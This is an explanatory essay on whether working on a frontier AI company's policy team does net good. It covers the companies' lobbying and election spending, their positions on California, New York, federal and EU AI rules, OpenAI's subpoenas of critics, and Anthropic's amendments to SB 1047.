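# Joining a frontier AI company's policy team: does it do net good when the companies lobby against regulation?

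## What do AI company policy teams do, and what do the companies spend on influence?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general AI models. Each has a policy team that deals with lawmakers and works on ideas for AI rules. Some staff took the job because they want better rules and thought a company would listen to its own people. Critics reply that the companies have fought such rules in Washington and in the states, and that a capable, trusted person on the team mostly makes the lobbying more effective.

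People often confuse the question of whether a company's lobbying does harm with the question of whether adding a particular person to its policy team makes things better or worse. Someone could think the lobbying is bad and still expect a given hire to make it somewhat less harmful, or think the lobbying is fine and expect the hire to change nothing.

### The jobs on a policy team

Government affairs staff present the company's positions to officials, and many of them are registered lobbyists. In its federal lobbying report for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) named seven in-house lobbyists, who contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. They lobbied on subjects including export controls, the Pentagon's procurement terms, a package of children's online safety bills and the Census Bureau's budget. Three of the seven were new to the list, and all three had worked in government.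 One had been a special assistant to the president and Senate liaison until January 2025, and another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Companies hire such people partly for their connections and the trust others place in them, which is what worries critics.

Policy research is closer to academic work. Researchers study AI's effects and possible rules for it, and may publish what they find without ever meeting lawmakers. For example, the well-known paper *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the work tasks of about 80% of US workers.

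Policy teams also handle policy communications, which means writing the company's public case. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026 under the heading "Global Affairs", is a good example. Whoever drafted it had to state in a few hundred words which political groups OpenAI funds and which it does not, knowing that reporters, congressional aides and the company's own engineers would look for gaps.

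Senior staff set a company's policy positions, so a junior lobbyist will usually be arguing for one that somebody else chose. At OpenAI the senior figure is Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, who came to technology from Democratic politics. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that when employees grew unhappy with the company's political activity in May 2026, they confronted Lehane at a meeting that one of them described as tense. At Anthropic, Jack Clark, a co-founder, was head of policy for years. A co-founder may have more standing with the chief executive than a hired political professional, and both have far more than a new recruit. How much junior staff can shape the positions is much harder to see from outside, and probably varies with the job. A researcher who picks the next study has some discretion that a lobbyist with a talking-points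 memo lacks.

### What "net positive" means

Whether taking such a job is net positive depends on two comparisons. Suppose a former Senate aide gets an offer from a company's government affairs team. If she turns it down, the company hires the runner-up, so her effect in the job is only the difference between what she would do there and what the runner-up would do. Call that difference *A*. She would also be giving up her best other job, perhaps at a watchdog group, where she would have made some difference over the person who gets that post instead. Call that difference *B*. Taking the company job is net positive only when *A* is greater than *B*. Most of the company's lobbying would go on without her, so only the harm she adds counts against her. If she has to argue for a bad position and is more persuasive than the runner-up, *A* can be negative, and it becomes more negative the more talented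 she is.

If a candidate turns down a government affairs job at an AI company, the company can find another lobbyist. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025. It is less clear whether the company could as easily find another who understands the technology and cares about catastrophic risk, and much of the disagreement about these jobs is over that question.

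### What the lobbying figures count

The best public record of what companies spend on influence comes from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Every quarter, a company with its own federal lobbyists must report how much it spent on lobbying, who its lobbyists were, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The amount is a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000. It covers contacts with federal lawmakers and officials, and staff preparation and research for those contacts. A company may calculate the amount using either the act's definition of lobbying or the tax code's, so small differences between companies' totals don't mean much.

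The lobbying totals that reporters usually quote cover only federal lobbying, although the big technology companies also put time and money into state and local politics (Fortune, 2026). This omission matters for AI because the best-known American fights over frontier AI safety have been over state legislation: SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024; SB 53, the narrower California law that followed in 2025; and New York's RAISE Act. The totals also leave out general public relations, advertising, and research that wasn't written for lobbying meetings. Election spending is reported through a separate system.

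OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published that October by POGO Investigates, the news division of the Project On Government Oversight. That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

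Lobbying spending by Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI clearly rose in the third quarter, but the total is less certain. POGO's figure of $7.5 million, up 23%, implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports only $4.4 million for that quarter: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. For the third quarter, the Albanian news report *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (24 Orë, 2026) gives a total of nearly $6 million, which is well below $7.5 million but still a record for each company. POGO may be adding the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which could count some money twice because a company's own total is supposed to include those fees.

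Google's second-quarter figures have a similar discrepancy. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google. The quarterly Google figures below use the lower series, which also appears in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The 2025 figure for Alphabet comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which credits it to Bloomberg. The 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI are Issue One's, as reported in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is from its own filing.

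| Federal lobbying, $ million | All of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 13.10 (Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million between July and September, the most of any big technology company. Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. The company registered to lobby only in March 2024, spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 had already spent more than in all of 2025. Its second-quarter spending was still only about a third of Meta's. The headcounts are just as uneven. Issue One found that Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists that quarter and Meta for 86, including those at outside firms. One more hire changes a team of seven more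 than it changes an operation of that size, whatever the hire does there.

Spending totals don't show what companies lobbied for. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), a standard federal filing, lists the GUARD Act, the Chip Security Act, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and more than a dozen other measures, most with a note such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The form has no box for support or opposition, so lobbyists on either side of a bill would file the same line. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, who holds that all of the money is on the side of no regulation, but adds that companies' stances vary and that some favor more oversight. Finding a company's position on a particular bill requires checking letters, testimony and endorsements.

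### Money in the 2026 elections

More money goes into elections than into lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (April 2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter, while the industry's leading figures had put more than $190 million into super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

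The best-known super PAC in AI is Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Its affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws.

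OpenAI and its critics disagree about how far Leading the Future is OpenAI's project. In its June post, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that it had no employee-funded committee, and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

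Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, found this account incomplete. Lehane was one of the people who advised on creating the super PAC, and people in AI policy circles believe that he picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told the outlet by text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesman for Leading the Future responded that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, make all the decisions. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Lehane had advised at the start and is not currently involved. Lehane has told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

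The accounts directly contradict each other only on whether OpenAI contributed its own money. The evidence that it did is weak, because it comes from one man at an affiliate who may have been using "OpenAI" to mean the company's president. Whether OpenAI influences the group is less clear. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's head of policy gave advice when the group was founded, or that OpenAI's president is a major donor, and the group could take OpenAI's wishes into account without anyone directing it. Transformer also noticed that Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did, but the bill had already passed by then, so the timing is suggestive at most. For anyone considering a policy job at OpenAI, it is uncomfortable that the team's most senior person was involved, though a new hire presumably would not be.

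Meta set up two super PACs of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to them (Minkin, 2025, *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms*). Some of the industry's money went to races for state office, which federal lobbying reports don't cover. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found that technology interests, with Google and Meta among the big spenders, had put tens of millions of dollars into California contests that could decide the future of AI regulation and data centers.

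Anthropic, by contrast, gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favor AI rules, according to the New York Post's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which employees fund with voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year each and which can give directly to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic wants rules because they would hold back its competitors.

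The two camps spent against each other in a Manhattan congressional race. Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First Action passed $3 million to a committee supporting him, part of what Earle describes as a $10 million effort by groups with ties to Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Because both candidates were Democrats and each side spent millions, it's hard to say how much the attack ads mattered, though other legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill will have noticed them.

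The groups that want regulation did better in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, but doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that month, so a group's record may reflect which party's candidates it backed more than what it said about AI.

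## Which AI rules have the companies supported and opposed?

Anthropic has supported more AI safety rules than OpenAI, Google or Meta, though mostly the less demanding ones. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, but by 2026 it was lobbying for state safety laws that it had helped to shape. Google and Meta have often let trade groups argue for them, and the table marks where a trade group spoke for a company.

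| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favorable | Opposed unless amended | Registered "concerns", lobbied against it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Asked the state to accept other commitments instead | Endorsed | Opposed (trade group) | Mildly favorable once it had passed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Pressed for a version closer to SB 53 | Criticized the drafting | Opposed (trade groups) | Opposed (trade groups) |
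| Federal preemption, 2025 | Supported | Opposed the moratorium | Supported | Supported |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Federal rules, autumn 2026 | Mandatory testing, no power to block a release | Power to block in narrow cases | Companies certify their own models | No review before release |

### State safety bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to take "reasonable care" to keep the models from causing a catastrophe. Developers would also have had to file a compliance statement with California's attorney general and could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

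In a letter of August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the few available specialists would spread them too thin. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, he never argued that the precautions themselves were mistaken. The federal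 measures Kwon praised were largely voluntary commitments and bills to support testing and research, so waiting for federal action meant leaving most of these precautions to the companies for the time being.

Google and Meta also sent lawmakers long letters, in which they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections (The Markup, 2024). About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate passed it 29–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

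SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less. Large developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 as a "trust-but-verify" approach, but said it would still prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state ones.

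OpenAI's letter to Newsom of August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, was plainly about SB 53, though it didn't name the bill. In it, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort, that a state can't do tests requiring classified information, and that Chinese competitors would ignore California law anyway.

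The complaint about duplication has some merit. But California would have had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the promise it made by signing the European code, and OpenAI could have left the voluntary CAISI agreement. SB 53 also requires companies to publish some documents that the European code lets them keep private in certain cases. If Newsom had agreed, OpenAI would probably have had no new duties under the law.

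New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Trade groups representing Google and Meta, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had opposed it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June 2025 that the bill's key definitions were too broad and that its fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies.

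OpenAI tried to influence the New York law mainly through Governor Hochul. Nathan Calvin, who handles state affairs at the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had watered the law down by pressing her to align it with California's, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, a May 2026 interview with Lehane. Lehane didn't describe it that way, but said that he and his colleagues had had particular success with the governors of both states. A spokesperson for Newsom, California's governor, denied that any one party had engineered Newsom's decisions.

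### Preemption and "reverse federalism"

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane wanted a "voluntary partnership" between government and industry, with relief from "overly burdensome state laws" that could give Chinese companies an advantage (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI argued that state AI laws risked "bogging down innovation" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025)). It did not propose binding federal rules to replace the state laws.

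That spring, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The moratorium would have applied even if Congress passed no safety rules of its own. OpenAI supported it (Fortune, 2025), as did Google and Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it and proposed a national transparency standard (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025.

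President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

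With Congress stuck, OpenAI turned to lobbying the states. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism". A few big states pass nearly identical laws, which become a national standard in practice, and Congress later adopts them. He told Politico that he modeled it on the technology industry's work on state data privacy laws. Many privacy advocates regard those laws as giveaways because they stop people from suing over violations. Lehane said Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, so the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

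After California and New York, the companies turned to Illinois, where OpenAI first backed a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Anthropic opposed it (Munis (2026)). After employees complained, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer calls much stronger. SB 315 adds mandatory outside audits to the disclosure and reporting rules of California and New York. Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected OpenAI to push for a bill that copied those two states' laws and left out audits.

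OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, goes further than any of the three state laws. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, that companies hire independent auditors every year, and that liability law include no blanket safe harbors. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, leaving states free to act on subjects such as child safety and energy. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi thought this could in principle be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

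OpenAI has wanted a single national standard since at least 2024, and has gone from supporting voluntary testing to accepting required audits as part of it. It also wants state laws to stop at roughly that point. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) names safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as the essential elements of a state law and warns of "policy creep" beyond them. Massachusetts has considered requiring independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months, and Anthropic broke with other technology companies over that bill (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). However, OpenAI backed four more California bills in September 2026, including ones on safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

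### The federal bills of autumn 2026

The FRONTIER Act drew the most attention of any House bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would set rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on those subjects. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws in force, an arrangement known as a federal floor.

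In July, a week before this bill was introduced, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and said that many of its provisions deserved support. The draft still offered preemption then. OpenAI may not support a bill that only sets a floor, because it would not create the single standard the company has asked for. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA wasn't among the nine organizations whose praise for the bill Trahan's office published.

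Anthropic wrote its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay these evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the results. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

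Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

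Anthropic's spokesperson had said that the draft represented the company's published Advanced AI Framework, but the two differ somewhat on when the government could block a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the major developers' policy statements, reports that the framework would let a new agency stop a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft requires the risk to be imminent, which would give the government less room to act early, since a risk can be significant long before it is imminent. Anthropic has been more consistent on preemption than its critics acknowledge. It opposed the 2025 moratorium, which put nothing in place of the state laws, and its framework accepts preemption only by a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, though that proposal may not be very strong.

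Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report carried by Newsquawk. Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, and after the leaked draft, people disagree about which is more likely.

Google and Meta disagree more than their trade groups' letters suggest. Google proposes an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would certify to this body that the model was ready. They would also undergo annual audits. Meta rejects review before release. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".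 Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in Meta's proposal.

Other bills before Congress range from an incident-reporting act to a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) calls the ban far more ambitious than the rest. None of the four companies has proposed anything nearly as ambitious.

### The European Union's AI Act

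The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies an agreed way to show they comply.

OpenAI's private and public positions on the EU AI Act differed. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. It wanted the strict duties to fall on companies that used such a model for risky purposes. Billy Perrigo of Time obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and revealed it in June 2023. A month earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable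 models. He then said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, and withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI told Time that officials had asked for its views in 2022 and that the technology and the draft law had both changed since. That explains part of the difference. A company can also sincerely want more regulation of future systems and less of the product it is selling now, which is roughly what OpenAI asked for.

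Google and Meta also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Google signed the code but warned that the Act could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still subject to the Act, which allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint counts it among the foundations for an American law, a major change from the position in its 2022 paper.

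### The subpoenas

In October 2025 Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner that summer to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It had also subpoenaed Encode while the group was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against its restructuring as a pretext to intimidate critics. He objected to handing over the messages and said OpenAI never replied.

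The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, got a subpoena too. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

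Kwon defended the subpoenas publicly. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups attacking it. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to harmonize it with other rules. It was fair to ask about Musk's money in a lawsuit against him, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI requested a lawyer's messages with legislators about a bill, or the names of reporters a critic had spoken to.

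Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company's legal tactics. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, but that "this doesn't seem great", and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Few employees of any company make such criticisms under their own names while still working there.

### What the trackers can see

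Several watchdogs keep records of what AI companies say about regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, gathers letters, endorsements and press reports and sorts them by company and bill. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, also uses the EU's lobbying register and requests for official documents, which can reveal papers a company never meant to publish.

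Even public letters are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute records OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53 and files the letter to Newsom under preemption, but many of the bill's supporters counted it as opposition. The institute also reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 over its requirements for outside evaluations and incident reporting, though Kwon criticizes neither in his letter. Trade group membership is also an unreliable guide to a company's position, since a company can pay dues to a group without agreeing with everything it says, and can let the group take the unpopular positions.

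Most meetings and draft amendments leave no public record. The institute's record for OpenAI on the RAISE Act is blank, although OpenAI's lobbyists substantially influenced the version Hochul signed. Anthropic's draft bill was leaked four months after the company began promoting its framework to lawmakers. Someone on either company's policy team would have known about that company's work much earlier than the public did.

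## Have policy staff changed company positions or public rules from inside?

Policy staff have influenced an outcome from inside only if a company's position or a public rule changed, someone on the staff helped cause the change, and it would not have happened anyway. The last condition is the hardest to establish because outsiders rarely see a company's internal arguments and nobody can observe what a different employee would have done in the same job.

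### Anthropic and the amendments to SB 1047

Anthropic's work on SB 1047 is unusually well documented. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators amended it. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter.

At that point the bill would have let the state sue developers for large penalties over inadequate precautions, even if no harm had occurred. It would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, yet found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong precautions.

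Dempsey wanted the state to make companies publish a safety plan, let them decide what went in it, and penalize them for lying about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey wrote that courts wouldn't blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made every change on its list.

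State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it about three weeks later. The table draws on Anthropic's letters, the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
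| Before any harm, penalize only missing or dishonest safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly met: no suits over negligent precautions before a catastrophe, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Count the quality of a safety plan in deciding liability | Met |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Met |
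| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not met |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not met |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the letter, which did not ask Newsom to approve the bill. Amodei wrote that the federal government might in theory be the right body to handle the risks the bill addressed, but that Congress would probably not act in time. OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill on the same day, in which it said that the federal government should handle those risks.

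Anthropic arguably weakened the bill. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, thought the framework had survived but with looser legal liability. Losing the power to act before harm occurs matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because a company facing claims for thousands of deaths may be unable to pay them, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Dempsey would reply that a state can't usefully enforce precautions that nobody understands yet, which was a fair point in 2024.

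The other reading is that Anthropic made the bill easier to pass. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might do so, and Senator Scott Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable". The votes don't show whether the amendments helped. The state Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May, before the amendments, and Wiener's office gives the final vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Wiener may have needed the concessions because opposition had grown over the summer, or they may have made little difference. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and thought the amendments were "more about optics than substance".

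They didn't win over the governor. In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Anthropic had not asked for changes on either point, and Amodei had considered the focus on large developers a strength of the bill. Newsom may have had other reasons too, since eight California Democrats in Congress had urged him to veto it.

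A policy team did change the text of a bill, and the bill's author credited the team. But Wiener said he had addressed the concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", so he might have made several of the same changes without Dempsey's letter. It is also unclear how much depended on Dempsey personally, since the chief executive cared enough to write to the governor himself. Because of the veto, no public rule changed that year.

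SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, looks much like Dempsey's proposal. Companies write their own frameworks, the state can penalize them for misleading the public about their compliance, and they usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had asked for. But SB 53 leaves out liability for catastrophes, which Dempsey had called the core of the proposal, so the law kept the parts that were easiest on companies. Anthropic may have supplied the template, but a group of experts convened by Newsom had also recommended transparency rules in the meantime. After the veto, a disclosure law was also the obvious compromise.

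### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. They also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for this, the Frontier Model Forum.

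Policy staff presumably did much of the negotiating, but that is weak evidence of their influence. The White House had asked for the commitments, and the companies had good reasons to agree regardless of who worked for them, since the commitments carried no penalties and could help delay legislation.

Nine more companies later joined. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures openness better than conduct. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments caused the behavior.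 For example, OpenAI had published a long report on GPT-4's risks four months before it made the commitments.

Safety frameworks have had more effect on the law. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. SB 1047 would have required something similar, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described it as a bill that "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. SB 53 then required large developers in California to publish their frameworks.

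This sequence is probably the best evidence that work done inside companies can end up in public rules. Once several companies have a framework, they can hardly tell a legislature that writing one is impossible. But companies can also cite their promises as a reason not to legislate, as OpenAI did with voluntary federal commitments in its 2024 letter against SB 1047.

It is unclear how much credit policy staff deserve. Dempsey's letter attributes Anthropic's framework to the company's leaders, including Amodei. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models, helped from outside, and the British government asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the same pressure.

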